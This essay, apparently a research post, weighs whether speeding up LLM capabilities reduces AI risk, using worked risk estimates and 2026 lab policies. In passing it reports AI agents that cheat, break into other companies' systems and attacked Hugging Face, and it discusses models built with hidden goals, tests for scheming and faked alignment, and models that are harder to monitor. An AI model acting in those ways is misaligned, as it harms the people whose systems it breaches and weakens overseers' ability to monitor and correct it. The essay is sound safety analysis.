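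These figures are mostly about LLM developers working on LLMs. LLMs seem to help them much more with engineering than with ideas, and Byrnes thinks ideas are what researchers lack for building brain-like AGI. He compares LLMs to search engines and programming tools, which can help researchers find the new approach but can't find it themselves. One commenter on his 2023 post disagreed, expecting that an automated process could try millions of ideas while combing through every published paper and program, and might find the right one without much insight. This kind of search is more worrying if brain-like AGI really needs so little compute, because each attempt would need little too.

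Hardware built for LLMs can also help other kinds of AI. About five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, and Alexander thinks most of that time went on scaling up. The chips now exist, so if somebody invented a better method in 2030, a leading company could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. AI researchers call such unused potential for rapid progress an overhang, and every data centre built for LLMs adds to it. The overhang matters less for an AI that can train on one gaming chip, but the extra hardware could still run far more copies of it.

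The success of LLMs also attracts people and money, some of which then move to other kinds of AI. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he had hit a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs. AMI took several of its leaders from Meta, and its investors include Nvidia, which makes the chips behind most LLMs. Money from the LLM boom is therefore already funding some of the work that might replace LLMs. AMI also plans to release code openly, so others can build on its findings.

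And if a rival contained an LLM, as Greenblatt expects, better LLMs would improve it directly.

### Which effect is larger?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause on giant training runs. Byrnes thought at the time that a pause was probably good if transformative AI was going to be much like existing LLMs, and probably counterproductive if it was going to be quite different. In his view scaling and algorithmic progress competed for the same effort, so holding back scale would push researchers towards new algorithms. The same reasoning supports the argument for LLM capabilities work, since it implies that rapid scaling keeps researchers away from the more dangerous work on new algorithms.

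When a commenter challenged him, he listed considerations on both sides. A pause might slow the search for new algorithms because research assistants built on LLMs would be worse, some discoveries might need very large experiments, and AI companies would have less profit to reinvest. It might also speed the search, since enormous training runs might be a distraction from better ideas. A pause would also make it cheaper to reach the frontier, so a wider variety of groups could get there and would have to compete on algorithms instead of size. He concluded, without much confidence, that a pause would probably mean more algorithmic progress.

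The commenter leaned the other way, arguing that plenty of people were already looking for new algorithms and a pause might not add many more, whereas better tools would make all of them faster. Byrnes had already suggested that they might disagree about how much LLM assistants would help, since he saw them as one more productivity tool. That view was defensible in 2023, but the assistants of 2026 can do days of engineering at a time, so their effect on the speed of research now deserves much more weight than he gave it.

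Byrnes's view seems to have changed. In 2026, a reader suggested that AI based on imitating people was closer to enhancing human brains than to building superintelligence. Byrnes took this as a possible reason to exempt LLMs from a pause. He said he usually stays out of that debate because he doesn't expect it to make much difference, but would side with pausing if he had to choose. He isn't certain that LLMs can't become superintelligent, and he thinks they could do serious, perhaps even existential, harm even if they don't. He also now expects efforts to pause LLMs to delay superintelligence slightly, partly because LLMs help with programming and research and partly because the LLM industry keeps adding to the world's compute.

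Since Byrnes expects superintelligence to be non-LLM, this last point implies that LLM progress brings non-LLM superintelligence closer. Both judgements are guesses about a small effect that nobody has measured. But Byrnes, who has thought about this kind of AI in the most detail, no longer seems to believe that LLMs are delaying it on balance.

LLM progress could raise p even if it also helps the rival, as long as it helps LLMs more. Suppose a year of extra effort brings an LLM-based superintelligence forward by six months and a non-LLM one forward by two. The LLM-based one then gains four months on its rival. If the same effort instead brought the non-LLM one forward by more than six months, it would lower p.

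### Should people try to build AGI from LLMs?

Byrnes supplies much of the case for thinking that non-LLM superintelligence would be worse, but he answers "No" when he asks, in section 2.9.1 of *Foom & Doom 2*, whether people should try to make AGI from LLMs given how dangerous brain-like AGI is.

He doesn't think it can be done. If it can, he expects the LLM-based AGIs to invent the more powerful and frightening kind of AI themselves. That would leave the world in the same position as before unless those AGIs were wiser or better at coordinating than humans, which he doesn't particularly expect. His main reason, though, is that he thinks LLMs would become AGI only by losing the features that make them fairly safe today.

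Byrnes thinks that p is close to zero and hard to raise, that reaching AGI first would not guarantee reaching superintelligence first, and that the work needed to raise p would also raise d_L. These are separate objections, so rejecting one does not answer the other two.

Byrnes also considers whether people should develop LLMs quickly for their ordinary benefits if LLMs will never be more than an ordinary technology. He answers "Ehh, maybe", and says he isn't enthusiastic because he isn't confident enough that LLMs will stay ordinary.

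### The argument needs a real contest

Advancing LLMs can make the first superintelligence more likely to be LLM-based only if either LLMs or another kind of AI could get there first and the two would arrive fairly close together. If LLMs cannot reach superintelligence, no amount of work on them will make the first one LLM-based. If they are clearly going to get there first anyway, more work can barely raise the probability.

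Uncertainty about p doesn't by itself show that extra work on LLMs could change which kind of AI arrives first. One person might put p at 50% because they expect a close race, and extra work could change the result of that race. Another might put it at 50% because they can't tell whether LLMs are a dead end or far ahead, and in either case extra work would change very little.

Most people will have a mixture of these beliefs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that LLMs can't reach superintelligence, a 40% chance that they are too far ahead to lose, and a 20% chance of a close contest. In the close contest, the push from the earlier worked example raises LLMs' chance of arriving first from 50% to 55%.

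| Situation | How likely | LLM's chance of coming first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs can't get there | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Close contest | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| LLMs are far ahead | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall (p) | | 50% | 51% |

With the dangers still at 20% and 95%, the one-point rise in p reduces the total risk by 0.75 points, compared with 3.75 points in the original example, which had the same p and the same push. LLM safety work still reduces the risk by 1 point, because it helps whenever an LLM comes first, whether or not the contest was close. At p = 50%, capabilities work reduces the risk more than safety work only if the chance of a close contest is above about 27%.

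Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance that a new approach or burst of algorithmic progress would cause a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, before AIs can fully automate AI research. He estimated about a 20% chance of such a jump at any point before extreme superintelligence. If a rival would catch up with LLMs mainly through such a jump, a close contest is less likely than the argument requires. But a rival could also gain on LLMs gradually, and some of the jumps he had in mind might come from advances in LLMs themselves.

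Even if LLMs are a dead end, work on their capabilities might help by drawing talent away from non-LLM research, which would delay a non-LLM superintelligence and leave more time to make it safe. That would lower d_N without changing p. It would only work if LLMs slow non-LLM research more than they help it, and Byrnes appears to have changed his mind about whether they do.

The dilemma also affects which LLM work is worth doing. If LLMs would otherwise stall, making them larger won't raise p much, but giving them whatever they lack might. Byrnes thinks they lack the ability to keep learning new things and storing them in their parameters for as long as they run. He doubts that anyone can make this work in an LLM, and says that if someone did, the model would become less friendly and more ruthless. The capabilities work most likely to put an LLM-based system first could therefore also do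 the most to make it dangerous.

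## How much could one more researcher or laboratory change?

The worked example assumed that one very able person could raise p, the probability that the first superintelligence is LLM-based, by a tenth of its value. A better estimate has to start from the person's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they do the work and what happens if they don't. If a researcher finds a cheaper way to train LLMs that somebody else would have found six weeks later, their counterfactual impact is six extra weeks of cheaper training.

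A commenter under Christiano's 2023 post on language model agents made this the main question, using the example of ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT instructed to destroy humanity. The commenter thought that if people were going to build such a program soon anyway, it was clearly useful to test something similar under controlled conditions first, but that building a better version nobody would otherwise have tried was probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that some cases remain unclear because nobody knows exactly what other people will try.

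People often excuse work that might do harm by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. Here that argument also counts against the work, because a researcher whom others would have replaced hardly raises p, the probability that the first superintelligence is LLM-based, even if she also hardly brings dangerous AI closer.

### Why Christiano would discourage it

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano called speeding up language model agents a "very unleveraged approach to improving safety", meaning that it would achieve little for the effort. He explained in a footnote that capabilities researchers will look for these improvements anyway. He was discussing agents he considered unusually safe, so his objection applies even if LLMs are the safer route.

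The history of chain-of-thought reasoning supports him. Several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model. Christiano says it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. Whoever thought of it first could have sped up the field by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all while the models were too weak to benefit.

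Christiano also thought that enthusiasts were already pushing hard enough to run short of compute and trained scientists, so each new enthusiast added less than the one before. He complained that the accelerating effects people claim for each new hire, idea or popular product add up to far more than all the progress there has been in AI. He was answering people who fear acceleration, but the complaint applies equally to people who hope to steer the field by joining it.

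### The size of the two fields

The effort going into AI has grown enormously since 2023. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, could add up to $88 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of this money pays for serving customers and for ordinary cloud computing, so these figures overstate spending on LLM research. But money is not these companies' main constraint. Microsoft recently cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

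According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. A $1 million donation toward that work would have paid for about 45 minutes of it.

Safety work is tiny by comparison. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. These figures rely on guesses about each organisation's numbers, based on its website, LinkedIn and publications. The technical figure is probably too low. One commenter noticed that revisions consistently raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the current count could be missing a third to a half of the field. The governance,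 policy and advocacy figure may be too high. An employee of one listed research centre commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the analysis that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 people work on the relevant topics.

Many people outside these organisations also do some safety research. Safety's share of papers at leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to an automated classification, and most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. Even so, the gap between the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers may be widening. The technical safety workforce has grown by about 21% a year, while a commenter on the 2025 count estimated growth in capabilities research at 30–40%.

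### A rough estimate

Estimating what one more person could do requires several assumptions:

- About 20,000 people work on LLM capabilities. This is a guess, equal to four companies the size of Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion in nine months and $6.6 million per employee over a year, which implies a staff of roughly 5,000.
- At the present pace, an LLM-based superintelligence is ten years away. Neither field grows in that time.
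- The pace of LLM progress rises with the square root of the number of people. Doubling the workforce makes progress only about 41% faster, because people compete for the same chips and ideas.
- p starts at 50%, and an extra year of lead for LLMs raises it by about five percentage points, as in the earlier calculation. The dangers are still 20% for LLM-based systems and 95% for others.
- Safety researchers have done about 3,500 person-years of technical work, which is what the count's growth rate implies, and they add 600 a year. Each doubling of the total cuts d_L, the danger from an LLM-based superintelligence, by 5–10%.

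One more person among 20,000 raises the pace of LLM progress by one part in 40,000. Over ten years, this brings an LLM-based superintelligence forward by about two hours. Two hours of extra lead raise p by roughly 0.00125 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 75-point difference in danger gives a reduction in total risk of about 0.0009 percentage points.

The table also includes a group of 3,000 because one commenter urged a few thousand safety-minded people to work on capabilities. For the laboratory, the table compares the world as it is with one in which the laboratory's staff and chips did not exist. The last two columns give the reduction in total risk in percentage points.

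| Who | Extra lead for LLMs | Rise in p | LLM capabilities work | LLM safety work by the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 2 hours | 0.00125 points | 0.0009 | 0.0008–0.0016 |
| 3,000 researchers | 8 months | 3.4 points | 2.5 | 1.0–2.0 |
| A laboratory of 5,000 | 19 months | 7.7 points | 5.8 | 1.3–2.4 |

In the original example, capabilities work reduced the risk nearly four times as much as LLM safety work did. That advantage disappears for a single researcher, because one person is a much bigger addition to the 600 people in safety than to the 20,000 in capabilities. Capabilities work does relatively better for large groups, since thousands of newcomers would quickly use up the easy gains in a field as small as safety. Gaining the one-year lead that a single genius provided in the example would take about 4,700 additional people.

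These estimates depend heavily on the guessed size of the workforce. If 100,000 people work on LLM capabilities, one more researcher has a fifth of the estimated effect. If there are twice as many safety researchers as counted, the estimated effect of one more safety researcher halves.

AI assistance doesn't necessarily make one person more important. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. More code doesn't always mean more progress, though. And if every engineer becomes more productive by the same factor, each one's share of the total doesn't grow, and it shrinks as AIs take over more of the research.

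### If others would have done the work

The table counts each researcher as an addition to the field. Suppose instead that a researcher takes a post that the next-best candidate would have done 90% as well. That brings an LLM-based superintelligence forward by about 13 minutes, and the reduction in risk falls to about 0.00009 points. The effect is larger if the unsuccessful candidate joins another LLM company, because the field then gains a person. Safety posts also have runners-up, so the comparison depends partly on which field turns away more good candidates.

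If a laboratory closed, its staff and chips could go to other developers. If 80% of them went to other LLM developers, the laboratory's existence would give LLMs about three months of extra lead instead of 19 and reduce the risk by about one point, which is less than the same people could achieve through safety work. On these assumptions, capabilities work reduces risk more than safety work only if at least a quarter to a half of the laboratory's resources would otherwise leave LLM development. This seems unlikely at present. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has more customer demand than its computing power can meet, so another developer would probably want its chips.

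The table also assumes a close contest between LLMs and other kinds of AI. If the chance of a close contest is only 20%, as in the previous section's example, capabilities work reduces risk about a fifth as much as the table shows. LLM safety work then reduces risk more than capabilities work does for the researcher, the group and the laboratory. The difference would be larger if LLM progress also helped rival approaches.

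### Rare talent

*When capabilities work is the safe bet* is about a "super genius", and an average is a poor guide to such a person's effect. Suppose she makes a discovery that speeds up all later LLM progress by 10%, two months before anyone else would have found it. LLMs gain about six days, and the risk falls by about 0.06 points, nearly 70 times the effect of an ordinary additional researcher. If nobody else would have found it for two years, LLMs gain more than two months and the risk falls by about 0.75 points.

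The chain of thought looks more like the two-month case. Christiano doubted that general innovations of this kind usually matter much in the long run, and he expected the detailed work of making products good at particular tasks to outweigh them. A discovery that others would miss for years is probably in an area few people are studying, such as continual learning that lasts for months. But Byrnes thinks this sort of ability would make LLMs more dangerous.

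An exceptional researcher could also make unusual discoveries about safety. We should expect more from her whatever she works on, so her talent favours capabilities work only if her particular ideas are about capabilities.

### Work that companies neglect

A new researcher or laboratory is harder to replace in work that companies have little reason to do themselves. A developer will pay for almost anything that makes its model more useful, but it may not accept a slower or less capable model in return for reasoning that people can follow. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than its predecessor but harder to monitor, so commercial progress does not reliably keep reasoning readable. The 2025 count lists only one organisation, with four people, under chain-of-thought monitoring. The count understates the effort because it gives each organisation a single label, and researchers at OpenAI also work on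 the problem.

In the earlier example, shifting probability from RL-heavy LLMs to readable ones lowered the total risk without changing p. Some of the work needed to cause that shift would be capabilities research, because readable agents must be good enough to compete.

A neglected research area can attract investment quickly. In 2023 Christiano worried that companies were putting billions of dollars into larger models and very little into agents, so that a small investment in agents might have a large effect. A commenter replied that people would mostly use language models as agents anyway, so nobody needed to promote that use. The commenter was right about the demand, and every leading developer now works on agents. Someone looking for neglected LLM work therefore has to choose something that will stay less profitable than the alternatives.

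### Laboratories that could steer the field

One laboratory might matter more through its example than through its share of the work. If a leading developer kept its models' reasoning readable, published its methods and still sold a competitive product, others might copy it. OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, for example, could spread this way. The estimate above leaves out the benefit that would then come from other companies' models.

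Competition limits how much a single laboratory can do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow the frontier on its own, but will accept outside evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, it can keep practices that put it at little disadvantage, but may have to abandon any that make its models noticeably worse.

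Laboratories also influence what their competitors do. The commenter who raised counterfactual impact warned that every major laboratory might build something dangerous because each expects the others to. They would be jointly responsible for the result, even though each could truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed nothing.

### What else the same person could do

Someone who can improve LLMs can usually measure them too, and Christiano thought measurement was the better use of those skills. He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were 5–10 times the harm from any acceleration it caused. He thought governments and company leaders might respond strongly to clear evidence, whereas the people pushing AI forward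 already know what their models can do. He acknowledged that he was defending his own project, since he had helped start the evaluation team that became METR. METR had only 31 people in the 2025 count, so an additional evaluator is much less likely to duplicate existing work than an additional capabilities engineer.

Safety work on non-LLM systems is even more neglected. The count lists one person under brain-like AGI safety, Byrnes himself, and about 29 people in groups it labels RL safety. Under the doubling rule, adding a second person to a field of one would lower the total risk by two to four points, about as much as adding 3,000 capabilities researchers, which is implausible. A very small field probably has easy progress left to make, but the problem could also be too hard for one more person to make a difference.

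### If LLM safety research also works on other systems

The comparison has so far assumed that LLM safety work doesn't reduce d_N, the danger from a non-LLM superintelligence, but some of it probably would. Suppose it reduces d_N by a fraction t of the amount that dedicated non-LLM safety work would. In the original example, where each option was a 10% change, LLM safety work then reduces the risk by 1 + 4.75t percentage points. This equals the 3.75 points from capabilities work when t is about 0.58.

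Even much less transfer would matter. A t of 0.21 doubles the value of LLM safety work compared with no transfer, because non-LLM systems account for 47.5 of the 57.5 points of total risk in the example. For a single researcher, little or no transfer is enough to favor safety work, since the two options were already about equal in the rough estimate.

An alignment researcher who reviewed the main methods was surprised by how many might transfer directly. Behavioural tests are the easiest to transfer, because testers can give the same tasks to any system that can attempt them, whatever its internal design. They could reuse tests for dangerous abilities, scheming and pretending to be aligned, along with the software that runs them. Researchers could also repeat experiments in which they train a model to cheat or pursue a hidden goal and then check whether their methods catch it. Training for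 honesty might transfer too.

The case for interpretability is more theoretical. Many current methods break a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at a time, and identify what each represents. These methods might work on other systems because any general AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. If different AIs also learn similar representations of the world, researchers could use an LLM to translate another system's internal activity into English. The researcher saw less reason to expect activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity, to transfer.

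LLM safety research could also help indirectly by producing LLMs that people trust to monitor another kind of AI. Greenblatt expects most methods to transfer to that other kind, but Byrnes doubts that training on human ratings would.

Research on the chain of thought transfers worst to non-LLM systems, which may not write down their reasoning at all. Work on keeping reasoning readable is attractive because companies neglect it, but most of its value depends on the first superintelligence being LLM-based.

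Even a method that runs on another system may give misleading results. A test that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might predict nothing about an AI that generalises differently. A deliberately misaligned non-LLM system might also be a poor model of one that became misaligned by accident. The researcher was considering systems at least as powerful as today's LLMs but not wildly superhuman, so t could be fairly high for the first capable non-LLM systems and much lower for a superintelligence.

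## What does faster progress cost in time to prepare?

In the previous estimate, 3,000 extra researchers increased LLMs' lead by eight months by bringing an LLM-based superintelligence eight months closer. That estimate included the benefit of making an LLM-based superintelligence more likely to come first, but not the harm from having less time to prepare. Researchers would have eight fewer months to make the system safe, and governments would have eight fewer months to prepare for it, so d_L would rise. If LLMs also helped people build a non-LLM system sooner, d_N would rise too. This loss of preparation time is the main objection to the whole argument, and it applies even if LLMs are the safer route.

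### The price of a lost year

A push to advance LLMs doesn't always reduce the time to prepare. If a non-LLM system still comes first, and the push hasn't sped it up, superintelligence arrives when it would have without the push. If an LLM would have come first without the push, superintelligence arrives earlier by the full amount of time the push took off LLM development. The expected loss of preparation time therefore grows with p, the probability that an LLM would have come first without the push.

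The table uses the push from the original example, which gives LLMs one extra year of lead, with dangers of 20% and 95%. The last column shows how many percentage points a lost year of preparation would have to add to the danger to cancel the benefit.

| Situation | Benefit of the better order | Expected time lost | Cost per lost year that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 1.47 points | 6 weeks | 13 points |
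| p = 50%, close contest | 3.75 points | 6 months | 7 points |
| p = 50%, but only a 20% chance of a close contest | 0.75 points | 6 months | 1.5 points |
| p = 90% | 1.25 points | 11 months | 1.4 points |

Nobody knows how much a year of preparation reduces the danger, but the example's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose an LLM-based superintelligence would certainly end in catastrophe if nobody prepared for it, and ten years of work bring the danger down to 20%. If the danger falls by the same amount each year, losing a year adds 8 percentage points, and the push does harm in every row except the first. If the danger falls by the same proportion each year (about 15%), losing a year raises it from 20% to 23.5%. The push then helps in a close contest but still does harm in the last two rows. Someone who thinks LLMs would be fairly safe without preparation should expect a lost year to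 add less danger.

The expected loss of time in the first row would more than double if the push also made the rival arrive two months sooner, even if LLMs still gained a full year on it.

### Work that extra people can't speed up

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that lost time can do far more damage than a count of person-years suggests. Many people can share some kinds of research, but other kinds need serial time, which adding people can't shorten. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces. Four people could finish these in 25 years, but adding more people wouldn't speed them up.

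Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the serial work will take 25 years. A project completes all 900 person-years of the shareable work, which is nine-tenths of the research, but brings AGI two years closer. AGI now arrives in 24 years, a year before anyone can finish the serial work. Soares was answering researchers who say that their work must do good on balance because it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. People who advance LLMs to change which kind of AI arrives first promise a different benefit, but they also leave less time for the serial work.

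Soares thinks the serial part is the work that needs new concepts. He suggests that Einstein and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck needed years of fairly solitary thought to rebuild the foundations of their subjects. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that has learned the old framework and is young enough to replace it. Studying the behaviour of existing models is much easier to divide among researchers. A capabilities researcher might reply that when AGI is close, the best minds will turn to alignment and do in a few years what would now take decades. Soares accepts that there may be many more researchers by then, but he expects them to have only a few years, and more people can't finish 25 years of serial work in five.

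Losing two years matters in the model because AGI is 26 years away and some pieces of the serial work take 25. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm. If it were ten years away, nobody could finish the serial work even without the loss, and one more researcher refraining from speeding up LLMs would not change that. Someone who expects superintelligence within a decade and also believes that some pieces take 25 years should want something that delays AI by far more than their own career could.

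Several people who replied to Soares doubted that alignment requires such long stretches of serial work. One noted that all his examples came from mathematics and theory. Engineers can often divide their work, this person argued, citing the speed of wartime technology. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once someone works that out.

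Another commenter thought rough, practical alignment methods might be enough, even without a complete general theory. If people can align an AI of about human ability, it can help them align a slightly stronger one, and so on. The methods must stay ahead of capabilities at every step, so this approach still needs time, but in many short periods instead of one long one.

A third reply is more favourable to capabilities work, because some serial research can't begin until there is something worth studying. The commenter's example was that interpretability researchers can't make sense of what a small image-recognition network learns from handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret a deeper network trained on a large collection of photographs. Better models might therefore let the slow work start earlier. This argument has weakened as models have improved, because researchers already have models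 far more capable than those they have managed to understand.

Someone else asked whether building AGI also has serial parts. If it does, safety-minded researchers who work only on the shareable parts of capabilities may hardly bring AGI closer. That would excuse much capabilities work, but it doesn't support the argument for advancing LLMs, because work that doesn't bring an LLM-based superintelligence closer doesn't lengthen its lead over its rivals either.

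### Can time lost now come back later?

Christiano replies to the objection in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, arguing that some of the lost time is regained later. He thought low investment in agents in 2023 had left an overhang of easy improvements that had not yet been made. As commercial incentives grew, investment would increase and developers would quickly make all of these improvements, perhaps when AI was already dangerous. Making them early would slow later progress because fewer would remain.

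He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half of that day later. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because by then more people would be working on the risks and could study failures in systems much like the ones they feared. Governments also respond to what AI can do, and he thought a day of policy work in 2023 was already worth well over two days of it a few years earlier.

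Let g be the fraction of a day that comes back and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect of speeding up by one day is then

net effect = g·v − 1

With g = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero. Christiano was sympathetic to any g from 0 to 0.9, and the result changes sign in the middle of that range.

| Share of the day that comes back (g) | Net effect, in days of 2023 value |
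|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 |

Superintelligence arrives earlier in every row. Even at the top of the range, the world loses a net tenth of a day and benefits only because the time it regains is more valuable than the time it loses. A higher v helps the argument, since at v = 3 the world has to regain only a third of the day to break even.

Christiano also explained in a footnote why g differs between kinds of progress. Speeding up everything by one day brings AGI exactly one day closer, so g must average zero. It is higher where investment is low, because a small field can easily expand later, and negative where investment is already high. He thought g was probably above zero for all software progress and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of chips.

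That footnote makes his guess hard to apply to 2026. Companies no longer neglect agents, so by his own rule the g for agents should have fallen a long way. AI systems' growing part in AI research also pushes g down. If the speed of progress depended only on how good AI already was, an improvement that arrived one day early would bring every later improvement forward by one day, and none of the lost time would be recovered. An overhang can return time only to the extent that something else, such as the supply of chips, determines the speed of progress.

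The other half of his guess has held up better. A day of safety research in 2026 is probably worth more than a day in 2023, because researchers can now study agents that cheat and break into other companies' systems. But those more valuable days have already begun. Speeding up LLMs now gives up some of the days that the trade was supposed to gain, in exchange for later days that would have to be even more valuable.

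Even in 2023, Christiano did not apply the argument to all progress. He thought the world would have been safer if people had trained something like GPT-4 in 2012, at great expense and on worse computers, because it would then have been hard to scale much further. But he judged that further acceleration from 2023 onwards would be harmful on average, since society had started to adapt to AI and was about to scale it up very quickly anyway. Some neglected areas of LLM research, such as continual learning, may still have a high g.

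### Which bottleneck comes first?

Byrnes objects to all arguments of this kind. He breaks a common version into three steps: most of the safety work that matters will happen in the final stretch before AGI, that stretch will go better if it begins sooner, and therefore people should begin it as soon as possible.

Byrnes thinks the second step depends on guessing which bottlenecks AI researchers and safety researchers will hit, and in what order. One commenter had argued for doing capabilities research now, because if people did it later, with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain, it would go faster and leave less time for alignment. On that view, progress in neuroscience is bad because it shortens the final stretch before AGI. Byrnes replied that one could just as well call it good, because it would make the final stretch begin sooner. The argument supports either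 conclusion until we know which bottlenecks will hold AGI back.

The usual case for starting early assumes that scarce computing power will slow AI progress in the final stage. Byrnes doesn't expect this slowdown, because he doesn't think AGI needs much computing power. If he is right, using up the overhang in LLM agents would not slow the non-LLM system he fears most.

His main objection is to the first step. Planning to do the important work in the final stretch only makes sense if the work fits into that time, and Soares confirmed that he objects for the same reason. Christiano's arithmetic has this weakness too. It treats a later day as worth a fixed multiple of an earlier one, but days regained at the end may be worth nothing for research that takes years.

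### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time", according to the text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

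After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it paused other training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

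Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon asked for much more time than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to understand dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology, but he argued that current models are an almost endless source of insight. He had changed his mind about the pace because AI was starting to help build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

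Amodei gives no figure for the reduction. If one extra year halved a danger of 20%, that year would lower it by 10 points, more than a push for LLMs would in a close contest. If the same reduction took two years, each year would lower the danger by 5 points, and the push would still reduce risk on balance in a close contest, though not in the more uncertain cases. One critic on LessWrong, who thinks Amodei is too confident in Anthropic, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% if the company led the field by only three months, and substantially lower if it had two or three years and used them well for safety.

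In November Amodei turned part of his proposal into company policy. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

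These are small amounts of time. If a year is worth 8 points, a six-week delay is worth just under one point, and only if it delays the first superintelligence by the full six weeks. When one company waits and its rivals carry on, the delay to the field is much shorter. Outsiders also can't check the dates, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company released new models in September, ten days after the first essay, and again in November. The same article notes that Anthropic had told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, about a delay of more than a month.

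In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, which is similar to the argument for advancing LLMs. He distinguishes it from what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic hopes to make other companies safer by leading the field and setting an example. He admits, however, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely.

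Others opposed slowing down for different reasons. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China. Amodei had in fact set the condition that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

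Some critics want Amodei to go further. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that excludes them. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included everyone would be desirable, and to explain why he believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely.

### When restraint is worth its costs

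Delay also does harm. People die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and civilisation remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, notes that about 0.75% of people die each year and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. On his figures, even if a safe superintelligence removed both risks, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares about the survival of civilisation, or about 1 percentage point, for someone who cares only about people alive today.

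This comparison depends on how fast the danger is falling, which may be unrelated to how high it is. A delay can be worthwhile at a danger of 10% if research is going well, and pointless at 90% if research has stalled. Carlsmith thinks it is quite easy to reduce the danger by a percentage point a year for the first few years, while easy progress remains, but maybe not for decades. He also warns that the other risks might grow during a delay, for instance if weaker AI systems made it easier to create biological weapons.

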